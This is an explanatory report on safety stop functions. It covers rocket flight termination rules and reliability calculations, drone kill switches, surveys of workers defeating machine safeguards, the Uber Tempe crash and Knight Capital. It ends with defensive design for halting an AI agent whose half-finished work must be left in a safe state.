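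Engineers also have to allow for the spread of the debris. The FAA defines a debris footprint as the area that contains all the hazardous pieces with at least 97% confidence. This is much stricter than containing 97% of the pieces. In an FAA example a vehicle breaks into 127 pieces. If each had an independent 97% chance of landing inside the area, all 127 would do so only about 2% of the time. For pieces that scatter around a point in a normal distribution, the boundary has to be this many standard deviations out:

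n = √(−2 × ln(1 − C^(1/N)))

Here C is the confidence and N is the number of pieces. One piece requires 2.6 standard deviations, and 127 pieces require 4.1. Engineers then add a margin for pieces that bounce or explode. For people on the ground, the FAA suggests counting inert debris as hazardous from an impact energy of about 15 joules, roughly that of a 1.5 kg weight dropped from one metre. For aircraft, a piece of debris counts as hazardous from a mass of one gram.

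The operator uses all this to set flight safety limits, which define when the system must end the flight. Some limits work like gates. For example, before a rocket crosses a populated continent on its way to orbit, the system can check the rocket's tank pressure, acceleration and course, and let it continue only if the values are within the expected range. The FAA says operators typically widen that range by 20% to allow for uncertainty.

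A badly placed limit can do harm by ending a flight too early. If ending a stray rocket's flight now would drop debris on a city, but waiting twenty seconds would drop it in the sea, it is better to wait. US law therefore requires operators to design their limits to avoid any abort that would increase collective risk compared with continued flight.

Losing the tracking data is harder to deal with, because nobody can tell whether the rocket is in trouble. A receiver may have dropped out, the rocket may already have broken up, or it may be turning towards land. Usually, a timer starts when all tracking data disappear, and the system ends the flight if the data don't return before the timer reaches zero. The FAA wants the timer to expire before the rocket could cross a limit, but to run long enough to allow for ordinary interruptions if the rocket was flying normally. Ending a flight needlessly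 also creates risk, even over the open ocean, where there are ships and aircraft.

### The commanded chain and the autonomous chain

In the traditional arrangement, a safety officer on the ground makes the decision:

1. Radar and signals from the rocket provide its position and speed.
2. Computers calculate the impact point and display it against the limits.
3. The officer decides to end the flight and operates the switches.
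4. A ground transmitter sends a coded radio command.
5. A receiver on the rocket checks the code and passes the command on.
6. Explosive charges cut open the tanks or motor casing, or valves shut off the propellant.

The last step depends on the engine. Valves can stop a liquid-fuelled engine, but a solid motor burns until its propellant is gone, so an explosive charge has to open the casing and release the pressure without detonating the propellant. On the Space Shuttle's boosters, the charge cut along about 70% of the motor's length.

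An older US rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces, covered the ground half of this chain, from the officer's switches to the transmitting antenna, including the power supply and air conditioning. It required that no single fault could block the command or send a false one.

The officer usually causes the longest and least predictable delay. The FAA notes that officers react more slowly if the rocket looked normal before it failed, and recommends measuring their delay with simulated failures and noisy data. Some officers learn to act before the rocket crosses the line. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*, an article about a company that sells autonomous units, ground staff have three to five seconds in total, with about 2.5 left for the decision.

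An autonomous system moves the decision onto the rocket:

1. Satellite navigation receivers and motion sensors on board measure its position and speed.
2. An onboard computer calculates the impact point.
3. It compares the result with limits that engineers loaded before launch.
4. If the rocket crosses a limit, the computer fires the charges or closes the valves.

A vehicle that ends its own flight doesn't depend on an officer's reaction time or a radio link, and its operator needs less ground equipment. But the limits set before launch must cover every situation, and a mistake in them is a systematic fault.

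### When US law requires flight abort

The American requirements are in Part 450 of Title 14 of the federal regulations. The FAA (2026) announced in March that all US commercial launch and re-entry licensing now takes place under this part, which consolidates four older rules. eCFR's *Safety criteria* is the government's online text, in its August 2026 version.

Part 450 limits the risk to the public as a whole to an average of 0.0001 casualties per launch, or one casualty per 10,000 launches. The risk to any one person must not exceed one in a million. The FAA also considers how many casualties to expect if the rocket fails, a figure it calls conditional expected casualties. If this figure exceeds 0.001 in an area the operator doesn't control, the operator must use flight abort or convince the FAA that the vehicle has demonstrated enough reliability to fly without it.

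| Conditional expected casualties for the worst foreseeable failure | Requirement for the abort system |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.001 | None under this test |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | A safety-critical system in which no credible fault increases the risk to the public |
| Above 0.01 | A "highly reliable" system, with a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence |

The two kinds of limit can lead to different requirements. Suppose a rocket has a 1 in 50 chance of failing near a town, and an uncontrolled failure there would cause 0.02 casualties on average. Without an abort system, the expected casualties are 0.0004 per launch, four times the limit. With a system that works nine times in ten and cuts the average to 0.001 casualties when it works, the figure falls to about 0.00006, which is within the limit. Part 450 still requires the better system, because an uncontrolled failure would cause more than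 0.01 casualties on average. An operator therefore can't justify a weaker system just by predicting that the rocket will rarely fail.

For the middle tier, the FAA's draft *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025) proposed a reliability of 0.900 at 95% confidence. A system fails if it doesn't end a flight when necessary or if it ends a normal one. The circular doesn't cover the software of autonomous units.

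The boundary between the tiers may change. In March 2026 the Aerospace Rulemaking Committee (2026), through which industry and government advise the FAA, recommended defining "high consequence event" and amending this part of the law. The August text of the law still had the existing thresholds.

### What 0.999 at 95% confidence means

A termination system is unused on nearly every flight but must work when needed, so its reliability is expressed as the probability of success per use, whereas the PFH of a machine's controls is a failure rate per hour. A reliability of 0.999 allows one failure in 1,000 uses. The 95% confidence means that if the true reliability were any lower, evidence this good would occur no more than 5% of the time.

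An engineer who wanted to show this by testing alone, without a single failure, would need n successful tests, where:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

That means 2,995 tests, or more than eight years at one a day. A single failure would raise the number to about 4,740. Each full test would also use up the charges and destroy the tank they cut open. The middle tier's 0.900 requires only 29 successful tests.

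A rocket needs less testing if it carries two separate sets of equipment, either of which can end the flight. Each set then needs a reliability of only about 0.97, because both would fail together less than once in 1,000 times if their failures were independent. Showing 0.97 takes 99 successful tests. But 99 tests of one set don't show whether a common cause could make both fail, so that evidence has to come from design rules.

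Those rules are largely in RCC 319, a standard from the Range Commanders Council, an organisation of US test and launch ranges. The FAA has accepted RCC 319 as a way to demonstrate high reliability. Its June 2025 edition, *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), has separate design and test requirements for receivers, batteries, explosive charges and autonomous units, among other parts. Engineers first test sample units that won't fly, under harsher conditions than they expect in flight. They then check every unit that will fly for manufacturing defects, and test the assembled system before launch.

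Engineers use analysis to calculate the final reliability figure from these tests. Under the older rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), they had to look for single faults that could disable the system and for "sneak circuits", unintended electrical paths that might trigger or block it. They also had to use a statistically valid model of the whole system. The calculated figure depends on the engineers having included every way the system can fail.

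Part 450 applies the figure separately to the equipment on board and on the ground. If both halves of a commanded system only just met it, the whole system would fail about once in 500 uses. The figure is also little guide to whether the limits are in the right place.

### Terminations that came late, wrongly or not at all

SpaceX's first full Starship flight, on 20 April 2023, shows that a destruct system can trigger correctly and still not break up the rocket at once. Fires in the booster cut its connection to the main flight computer, and the rocket lost control and began to tumble. According to the company's account of the investigation, which the FAA oversaw, the autonomous system then gave the destruct command and all the detonators fired as expected. But the rocket stayed in one piece for about 40 seconds, by Elon Musk's estimate, before breaking up over the Gulf of Mexico. Nobody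 was hurt.

The charges had presumably made holes too small to make the tanks fail quickly, and the thin air at that height did little to tear the tanks apart. Testing each detonator would not have revealed this. Under FAA guidance, the delay after a destruct command lasts until the impact point stops moving, so a test has to include the effect of the charges on the tank. SpaceX strengthened the system and requalified it before the next flight.

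Rocket Lab lost a working rocket on the first flight of its Electron, launched from New Zealand on 25 May 2017. Four minutes after launch, at a height of 224 km, safety officials ended the flight because they had lost the rocket's position data. The company's investigation found that a contractor had not switched on error correction in a piece of ground equipment, which corrupted the data. Rocket Lab's own equipment received the signal without the same loss. The officials had followed their rules, which were reasonable for a rocket that nobody could track, but they had no quick way to tell whether the fault was in the rocket or in the ground equipment. The next Electron reached orbit in January 2018 without major changes to its hardware.

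The autonomous system on Space One's first Kairos rocket destroyed it about five seconds after lift-off in Japan on 13 March 2024. The company found that the first stage had produced less thrust than predicted, so the rocket fell behind its planned path and crossed a limit stored in the system. The system worked as designed, but its designers had set the limits too tightly.

A small error in thrust matters more at lift-off than later. As an illustration (these are not Kairos's figures), if a rocket's thrust is twice its weight, half of it only holds the rocket up. A 5% shortfall in thrust then reduces the acceleration by 10%, and after five seconds the rocket is at 110 metres instead of 123. Engineers can find limits that are too tight by simulating flights of a healthy rocket with low thrust and checking whether any end in termination.

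On 25 January 2018, flight VA241, an Ariane 5, left French Guiana about 20 degrees south of its planned course because engineers had aligned its navigation units to the usual 90 degrees instead of the 70 this mission needed. The rocket passed closer to the town of Kourou than it should have, but the safety team did not end the flight. It released two satellites into the wrong orbit, and they later used their own propellant to reach their intended positions.

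The public summary of the inquiry covers the wrong value and the checks that missed it, but not whether the rocket stayed within the termination limits or the officers let it continue after it had crossed one. Nobody was hurt and both satellites were saved, but that doesn't settle whether the decision was right, because a second failure near Kourou could have dropped the rocket on people.

The navigation error also shows that an autonomous termination system needs a source of position data separate from the one used for guidance. The rocket's guidance computer calculated that it was on course. A termination computer using the same navigation units would have made the same error, whereas a separate satellite receiver would have shown the deviation.

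### The drone that ignored its kill switch

On 4 July 2019 the company Alauda demonstrated its Airspeeder, a 95 kg unmanned prototype of a flying racing car, at Goodwood in southern England. The remote pilot lost control and operated the kill switch, which had no effect. The aircraft climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. When its battery ran out, it fell into a field about 40 metres from occupied houses.

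Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that Alauda had not designed, built or tested the aircraft to any recognisable standard, and that its build quality was poor. The Civil Aviation Authority had permitted the flight based on a safety case that contained several untrue statements, and had not inspected the aircraft. A ground test might have shown beforehand whether the switch could stop the motors, particularly if the testers had also disabled the normal control link.

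Drone designers can choose between several responses, and they differ in how much of the drone must still work:

| Response | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Engine cut-off | The command link and a switch in the motor supply | The drone falls at high speed |
| Parachute | The trigger, enough height and, on a multicopter, a way to stop the rotors | Wind carries the drone away |
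| Return-to-home | Navigation, autopilot, motors and battery | The drone flies into an obstacle or follows a wrong position |
| Geofence | Navigation and autopilot, or a separate unit that can end the flight | The drone crosses the boundary because its position is wrong |

A 10 kg drone that loses power at 120 metres would hit the ground with almost 12,000 joules of kinetic energy if there were no air resistance. Under a parachute, at 5 m/s, it would land with 125 joules, which is still about eight times the FAA's threshold for inert rocket debris. The descent would take about 24 seconds, in which an 8 m/s wind would carry the drone about 190 metres. Over an empty field beside a road, cutting the motors could be safer than opening the parachute, because a drone under a parachute might drift onto the road.

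Return-to-home is a good response to a lost radio link, because the rest of the drone probably works. It is useless when the autopilot is faulty, because the autopilot has to fly the drone home. The same is true of a geofence that works only by commanding the autopilot to turn back.

The EU's Delegated Regulation 2019/945 requires untethered C5 drones and all C6 drones to have a means of ending the flight that is independent of the automatic flight control and guidance system, as must be the way the pilot activates it. Operators use these two classes in two standard kinds of higher-risk operation. The means of ending the flight must force the drone down and prevent it from flying on sideways under power, so return-to-home does not qualify. For C6 drones, which may fly out of the pilot's sight, it must also be independent of the geofence. For C5 drones, it must include a way to soften the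 impact, such as a parachute.

Part 107, the general US rule for small drones, doesn't require a separate termination system. For US rockets, Part 450 sets reliability and design requirements but doesn't include the European wording about the autopilot. The older launch rules did require a termination system to work independently of the rocket's other systems.

### Whether a person should make the decision

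The main reason to replace the officer with a computer is speed. If the impact point moves 10 km per second, saving 2.5 seconds lets the operator place the limit 25 km closer to a coast, or protect people that a slower system couldn't. A computer also applies the same rule every time, while an officer may hesitate to destroy a rocket that seemed to be working a moment ago. The FAA still lets a human officer act on signs of erratic flight that no numerical limit covers, but calls sufficient quantitative rules "a far more reliable solution, both for safety and for mission assurance".

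The argument for keeping the officer is that a person can notice when a rule doesn't fit. Someone watching Kairos might have seen a slow rocket climbing straight up and let it continue. But the officer would have had to make that judgement within five seconds of lift-off and would have needed permission to overrule the limit. People were in charge of both the Rocket Lab flight, which they ended although it was sound, and VA241, which they let continue far off course. Five cases can't show which method fails more often, especially because needless terminations and spectacular failures are investigated more than flights in which the system correctly did nothing.

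Using both methods still leaves a choice between missing fewer necessary terminations and wrongly ending fewer flights. Suppose an officer and a computer each miss one necessary termination in 1,000, and each would wrongly end one sound flight in 1,000. If either can end the flight and their errors are independent, they miss only one necessary termination in a million, but wrongly end about one sound flight in 500. If both have to agree, they miss about one necessary termination in 500, but wrongly end only one sound flight in a million. Near a town the first arrangement is better, because a missed termination could kill people. Far out at sea, the case for it is weaker.

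For most uncrewed rockets, a computer is probably the better choice for deciding when to end the flight, provided that it has its own navigation and that people have tested its limits against weak but healthy flights. The hours engineers have to question a limit before launch are more useful than the two or three seconds an officer has afterwards. Drones often leave more time to decide. The pilot at Goodwood recognised the loss of control and operated the switch, but the motors did not stop. An automatic decision would have made no difference if it had relied on the same equipment.

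## Keeping people from defeating the safeguards

A stop function that passed all its tests can still fail to protect people if someone has since bypassed it. Engineers call this "defeating" a safeguard, which means making it ineffective, temporarily or permanently, for example by removing a guard, bypassing a switch or changing a software setting. The motive is usually practical rather than malicious. The safeguard slows people's work or makes part of it impossible, and defeating it solves the problem immediately.

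### Two German surveys

The most detailed figures come from *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a study of metalworking companies in Germany. The researchers used two questionnaires, although they would have preferred to inspect the machines. There were about 133,000 companies, and visiting them all could have paralysed the accident insurers for years, according to the full report on DGUV's website.

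About 940 people filled in a short questionnaire, mostly while attending training courses in 2004. Around 65% of them were inspectors or safety specialists. On average, they estimated that just under 37% of protective devices on machines were defeated. Company safety specialists, who presumably knew their own machines best, estimated just under a third.

Inspectors completed the longer questionnaire when they found a defeated safeguard on a routine visit, which happened 202 times. These cases can't show how common defeating is, because the inspectors recorded only machines with defeated safeguards. They are much better evidence of why people do it, since the inspectors could ask the operators on the spot.

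DGUV's research institute, the IFA, ran a new survey between 2020 and 2022. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports answers from 839 people across all industries, most of them safety specialists. The IFA recruited them at trade fairs and through journals and social media. For example, *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022) included an open invitation to every company safety specialist. People who had often seen safeguards defeated may have been more inclined to take part.

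| | 2006 study | 2020–2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | Metalworking | All |
| What respondents estimated | Share of protective devices | Share of machines |
| Defeated temporarily | 23% | 17.2% |
| Defeated permanently | 14% | 10% |
| Total | 37% | 27.2% |

One total is the share of safeguards that were defeated and the other is the share of machines with at least one defeated safeguard, so they don't show that defeating fell by a quarter. If every machine had three safeguards and people defeated one in ten of them at random, 27% of machines would have at least one defeated safeguard. If people who defeat one safeguard usually defeat the others too, the two percentages would be much closer together. The surveys also covered different industries. For wood and metal processing alone, the figure in the later survey was 39.6% of machines. Most of that survey's respondents (57.3%) believed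 that defeating had become less common over the previous ten years, but neither survey can confirm this.

Both totals are also averages of opinions, and the later survey's answers varied widely. It is safer to say that safety specialists believe defeating safeguards is common than to quote either percentage as a measurement.

A third figure, about 10,000 injuries a year, is weaker still. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) presents it as a finding of the IFA survey, but the survey's full report doesn't contain it. Apfeld (2011), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, gave 10,000 accidents and eight deaths for 2008. Respondents in 2004 attributed a quarter of machine accidents to defeated safeguards, so the figure may be a quarter of some 40,000 accidents. The insurers couldn't count these accidents directly because their statistics had no code for defeated safeguards.

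### What managers knew

The IFA asked whether a superior had known that a safeguard was defeated. Of the respondents, 50.7% said yes and 16.9% gave a clear no. The survey report treats this knowledge as tolerance, but a manager who found out about a defeated guard and had it repaired the same day would also count as having known.

| | A superior knew | No superior knew |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with defeated safeguards | 33% | 22.9% |
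| Machines with permanently defeated safeguards | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Respondents reporting an accident caused by defeating | 36.8% | 17.9% |

DGUV concludes that managers have an immense influence on whether workers defeat safeguards. This is plausible, because workers notice what their manager ignores. But the same person answered all the questions, and some respondents advised several companies. An adviser to twenty companies is more likely than an adviser to two to have come across both an accident and a manager who knew about defeated safeguards. Company size also plays a part. Respondents put the share of machines with defeated safeguards at 37.1% in companies with fewer than 50 employees, compared with 23.1% in large ones, and managers in the small companies more often knew about it. Small companies may lack the money for better machines as well as the will to enforce the rules.

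Managers can be convicted of a crime for tolerating the removal of a safeguard. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) describes an accident that killed an apprentice at a glass-grinding machine from which someone had removed a light barrier. A court convicted the company's management of grossly negligent killing because it had tolerated the removal, and imposed a prison sentence and a fine. Members of the maintenance and production staff also had to pay fines.

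At a Bavarian sawmill, someone had removed the safety switch from the door of a machine's enclosure. A 24-year-old worker went through the door to clear a fault, the machine kept running, and he was injured. Hofmann (2010), in *Betriebsunfall im Sägewerk*, reported that the production manager stood trial for not having the switch refitted, and that the judge dropped the case in return for a €1,500 payment to charity.

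### Thirty-five minutes a shift

Suppose a machine on the packing line jams 30 times a shift. With the interlock working, each jam takes 90 seconds to clear, because the worker has to wait for the gate to unlock and the machine then repeats its start-up sequence. With the interlock defeated, it takes 20 seconds. The interlock therefore costs the worker:

30 × (90 − 20) = 2,100 seconds, or 35 minutes

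This is about 7% of an eight-hour shift. If the company bases its production target on the faster method, a worker who uses the interlock will miss the target every day.

Now suppose the chance of a serious injury is one in a million each time someone clears a jam with the interlock defeated. The worker clears 6,600 jams over 220 shifts, so the chance is about 0.7% a year. The worker saves 35 minutes a day and has a 94% chance of going ten years without a serious injury, but a company with 50 such workers should expect one about every three years.

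In the 2006 study, inspectors and safety specialists rated the danger from the defeated safeguards at 4.23 on a scale from 1 to 6, while the operators of the same machines rated it at 2.53. The study attributes the difference to learning. An operator who has defeated a guard a thousand times without an accident concludes that nothing ever happens. The operator is also rewarded every day with quicker work, and usually nobody objects.

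The answers about tasks and types of safeguard fit this explanation. In the later survey, respondents most often said that people defeat safeguards when troubleshooting and clearing faults (63.3%), setting up (52.1%) and doing repairs (51.1%). These jobs require someone to get close to the machine and watch it move. Of the respondents, 45.4% said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as gates, but only 14.9% said this of devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less.

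When someone defeats a safeguard for a rare job, it often stays defeated. In 69% of the relevant cases in the 2006 study, nobody had restored the safeguard when the machine went back to automatic operation. About 5% of the operators didn't know that they were working at a machine with a defeated safeguard.

### Removing the reason first

If people defeat safeguards because they gain something by it, the designer can look for the gain in advance. The IFA has developed an assessment matrix for this, which is now also available as a web app, and ISO 14119, the standard on interlocks for guards, contains a similar one. The matrix has a row for every task. The assessor works through it like this:

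1. List all the tasks people do at the machine, including setting, cleaning, clearing jams and looking for faults.
2. For each task, check whether the machine has an operating mode for it, and whether someone can do the task in that mode without defeating a safeguard.
3. Note what a person would gain by defeating the safeguard, such as time, a better view, greater precision or less physical effort.
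4. Change the machine so that the gain disappears or becomes too small to matter.
5. If some incentive remains, make the safeguard harder to defeat.

A "no" in step 2 is the most serious result, because the worker then has to choose between defeating the safeguard and not doing the job. In the 2006 study, there was no safe way to do the work on 30 to 40% of the machines on which people had defeated safeguards for automatic operation or setting. Most machines in the sample were fairly recent, with 58% dating from 1995 or later.

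For the packing line, part of the completed matrix might look like this:

| Task | What the worker gains by defeating the safeguard | Change that removes the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing a jam | 70 seconds each time | Fewer jams and a faster restart |
| Adjusting the gripper | The arm can move while the worker watches from close up | A setting mode with reduced speed and an enabling switch |
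| Looking for a fault | A clear view of the moving parts | A window in the guard or a camera |
| Cleaning a sensor | The rest of the line keeps running | A sensor that workers can reach from outside the fence |

Suppose the start-up sequence takes 60 of the 90 seconds spent clearing a jam. If the machine needed only 10 seconds to resume safely where it left off, the worker would lose 10 minutes a shift instead of 35. Halving the number of jams as well would reduce the loss to 5 minutes. The company would also get more production out of the machine, which would make the change easier to pay for.

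KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) gives manufacturers the same order of priority: remove the incentive to defeat safeguards, then make defeating them harder, then detect it. Obstruction should not come first because workers can quickly recover the time they spend defeating a safeguard. In the 2006 study, this took 12 minutes on average, and about three-quarters of cases required no special tool or purchase. A worker who saves 35 minutes per shift recovers those 12 minutes during the first shift. Even if a better switch made the job take ten times as long, the worker would recover the time during the fourth. A determined worker might also take down the whole guard instead, which is worse.

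Making a safeguard harder to defeat is still useful when people have little to gain from defeating it, since few people will spend two hours to save two minutes a day. For example, the designer can use switches that respond only to their own coded counterpart, or mount the switches where people can't easily reach them.

Detecting a defeated safeguard usually relies on the controller checking whether its signals make sense together. If a machine has reported 30 jams during a shift and its gate has apparently never opened, someone has probably defeated the interlock. The check needs some tolerance, because a worker may have cleared a few jams from outside. Without that tolerance, the check will cause needless stops, and people will look for a way around it too.

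Buyers have the best opportunity to apply the method, because changing a specification is much cheaper than rebuilding a machine. DGUV recommends that buyers list every task in the specification and let future operators and maintenance staff review the offers. In the IFA survey, 65.2% of respondents from large companies said their company took the defeating of safeguards into account when buying machines, compared with only 34% of those from small companies. The manufacturer's fitters also need to set a good example. More than a fifth of respondents had seen fitters defeat safeguards, typically during installation and test runs.

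Owners of existing machines sometimes worry that adding an operating mode will make them legally responsible as manufacturers. DGUV explains that, under German rules, it generally does not if the new mode reduces the risk. Leaving the machine as it is is legally no safer, since DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* says that companies must not operate machines that give people a strong incentive to defeat the safeguards.

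### A checklist tested in four companies

Few people have tested whether such methods work. Haghighi and colleagues (2020), in *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards*, tried out a spreadsheet that extends the matrix to 72 possible incentives. These cover ergonomics, productivity, behaviour, the machine and its safeguards, and the company's attitude to safety. Five safety practitioners in four companies applied the spreadsheet to 37 activities on 18 machines.

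For each safeguard, the practitioner records whether people already bypass it (A), whether they don't but have a reason to (B), or whether they have no reason to (C). The practitioner then rates the effect of each incentive as zero, slight or significant. The spreadsheet combines the answers:

- **High:** A, and at least half of the incentives present have a significant effect.
- **Significant:** A, and fewer than half do.
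- **Moderate:** B, with at least one incentive.
- **Low:** C.

The practitioners recorded 20 combinations of activity and safeguard in which people were bypassing the safeguard. Convenience was one of the reasons in 18 of them. In 17, workers had to remove the safeguard to do the job because the machine had no suitable operating mode. At one company, people programming a robot bypassed its cell's emergency stop function, which triggered when someone pressed the button or opened the enclosure.

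All four companies considered the resulting levels accurate, and three said that the tool would help prevent bypassing. Two said it was suitable for estimating the probability of bypassing, one said it wasn't, and one didn't answer.

That doubt is reasonable, because the tool reserves its two upper levels for safeguards that people already bypass, so it largely describes the present. A new gate that takes up 35 minutes of workers' time each shift would be rated "moderate" until somebody defeated it, but a designer needs the warning before then. The companies also judged the tool by their own impressions. A more convincing trial would apply it in some plants and not in others, make the changes it suggests, and have inspectors count the defeated safeguards a year later.

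The tool is still useful for deciding what to fix first. It also shows how much the reasons for defeating safeguards differ from job to job, which a general warning to the workforce can't address.

### False alarms and the designers who suppress them

Safeguards that stop a machine unnecessarily also give people a reason to defeat them. False alarms are among the 72 incentives, although none of the four companies reported them.

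False alarms are hard to avoid when the danger is rare. Suppose a test car is about to hit something once every 100,000 km, and its software wrongly predicts a collision once every 1,000 km. Of every 101 emergency stops, 100 will be needless, and any of them could cause a driver behind to run into the car. After fifty needless stops, the engineers will be tempted to suppress the stops, which takes an afternoon, instead of improving the software, which may take a year.

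The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. The rig's chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, told investigators that its general alarm had been set to "inhibited" because managers did not want false alarms to wake people at night. With this setting, the sensors still reported gas and fire to a control room, but the alarm did not sound automatically. Transocean, which owned the rig, replied that the setting was deliberate and in line with accepted maritime practice. The US Coast Guard's 2011 report listed the bypassing of gas alarms and automatic shutdown systems among the rig's safety failings.

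Engineers had built the suppression into the design of a test car that hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber had fitted the car with its own automated driving system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its report on the crash in November 2019.

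The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Whenever the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path properly. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay, called "action suppression", to avoid braking hard for false alarms. During that second the system checked the danger and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the system did not warn her until the second was up, when only 0.2 seconds remained. It then sounded the alarm and began to slow the car gently, because Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the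 collision. The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

The car was travelling at about 69 km/h when the one-second delay began, some 22 metres from the point of impact. On a rough calculation, braking at 7 m/s² over that distance would have slowed it to about 28 km/h when it hit her, or perhaps 40 km/h allowing for the time the brakes need to build up force. Pedestrians are much more likely to survive at those speeds.

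The car, a Volvo, also had its own automatic emergency braking. Uber switched this off whenever its self-driving system was in control, because the two systems' radars could interfere and their braking commands could conflict. Volvo later simulated the collision in 20 variations. Its braking system avoided the impact in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 16 km/h in the other three.

Each of these decisions had a technical reason, but together they left the operator as the only safeguard, and she had been looking at her phone. Some months earlier, Uber had also reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. After the collision, Uber removed the delay and kept the Volvo system switched on.

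The car could have limited false alarms without giving up the stop. It could have braked moderately while it spent a second checking the danger. Braking at 3 m/s² would have slowed it by 11 km/h, and a false alarm would have caused only a mild jolt. A simpler, independent system could also have been left able to brake hard, just as the certified scanner can stop a robot whose camera has no safety rating. A company that suppresses a stop should at least record how often it does so and check whether any of those stops were needed.

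### Blaming the worker or the design

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the Tempe collision, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. In the German glass-grinding case, management received the heaviest penalty.

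There is a case for holding workers responsible. German law requires them to use machines and safeguards as intended and to report defects they can't fix. KANBrief says people defeat safeguards even on machines that offer a safe way to do the job, although it attributes this mainly to poor ergonomics. In the 2006 study, about 29% of operators considered themselves brave and said they gladly accepted the higher risk. In the later survey, 48.8% of respondents wanted management to take tougher action when it found a defeated safeguard.

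But punishment works only if somebody notices the offence, and people could quickly undo about 90% of the defeats in the 2006 study. A worker who fears a penalty can restore the guard before an inspection and defeat it again afterwards. The company then loses the information it needs to improve the machine. Whoever takes over the punished worker's job also still faces the same 35 minutes.

The evidence favours starting with the design, because so many machines offered no safe way to do necessary work. A fair first question is whether a trained person could have done the job in the time allowed with every safeguard in place. If not, the people who designed the machine, bought it or set the target are mainly responsible. If the safe method was available and reasonably quick, discipline is justified, and should extend to any manager who knew the safeguard was being defeated and did nothing.

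Because improving machines takes time, Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, calls supervisors the best protection until every workplace has safeguards that are easy to use and hard to defeat. When supervisors find a defeated safeguard, DGUV advises them to have the machine made safe immediately and then ask the people who work there why it happened, without assigning blame. Once the company has removed the cause and trained the operators on the change, it should keep spot-checking. If the safeguard is defeated again, the company has probably missed one of the reasons.

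## Applying the same design rules to AI systems

An AI agent uses a language model to plan and carry out a task over many steps with little human involvement. Suppose a company's purchasing office uses one to write to suppliers, run code that updates the price database, and pay invoices. As Perez explains, the model produces only text, such as a request to send an email. A conventional program carries out the request using credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give access to accounts. The company can therefore stop the agent by ordinary means, such as cancelling a key, whatever text the model produces.

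One morning an employee notices that the agent is ordering from a supplier nobody has heard of. By then the agent has sent 40 of 200 emails, submitted a payment that the bank has not yet confirmed, changed half the prices in the database, and scheduled a job for midnight.

### A safe state for half-finished work

Ending the program would change none of this, and the midnight job would still run. The agent is in a safe state only when nothing it has started can still take effect, no transaction is half done, and the records of its actions are intact.

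| Unfinished work | If the program ends now | Design that makes the stop harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Price changes | Half the prices are new and half are old | One database transaction, which the database discards unless it is complete |
| Unconfirmed payment | Nobody knows whether the bank has paid | A unique reference, so that staff can look it up and a retry can't pay twice |
| Emails to suppliers | 40 suppliers have a message that the other 160 don't | An outbox that holds each message for ten minutes |
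| Midnight job | The job runs anyway | A scheduler that checks the agent's permission before it starts a job |

A database transaction is fail-passive because an interrupted change has no effect. An outbox delays sending a message, which leaves time to cancel it. Perez recommends such delays for actions that are hard to reverse, but only where the possible harm justifies the wait.

Some actions cannot be undone and can at best be corrected. If the agent has cancelled an order by mistake, staff can send a second email to apologise, but the supplier may already have sold the goods. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal from Google Cloud for "undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions so that staff can reverse them together.

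An agent also has something like a stopping distance:

loss = spending rate × (time to notice + time to cut off access)

If the agent pays four €500 invoices a minute and is stopped after 30 minutes, €60,000 has already been lost. If the payment service limits payments to €5,000 in any one hour, the loss over the same half hour is at most €5,000, even if nobody reacts.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

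Trading firms faced this problem long before language models. In the summer of 2012 Knight Capital, a US broker, installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to stock exchanges. On 1 August, customers' orders triggered a disused function on the eighth server. The function kept sending orders to the exchanges because it no longer detected when the customers' orders had been filled. Knight made about four million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost more than $460 million.

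The US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight $12 million in 2013. It found that the firm's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the emails were not designed as alarms and nobody acted on them. Staff then looked for the fault while trading continued. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to make the same mistake.

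Since January 2018, the European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. Firms must also know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from, so they can stop one algorithm and leave the others running.

Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades. Knight was left with unwanted holdings and short positions worth several billion dollars, and had to close them at whatever price it could get. The European rules therefore also require firms to plan how they will manage open orders and positions, and to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. A kill function would have helped Knight only if someone had used it before looking for the cause of the unwanted trades.

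### Handing over to a simpler program

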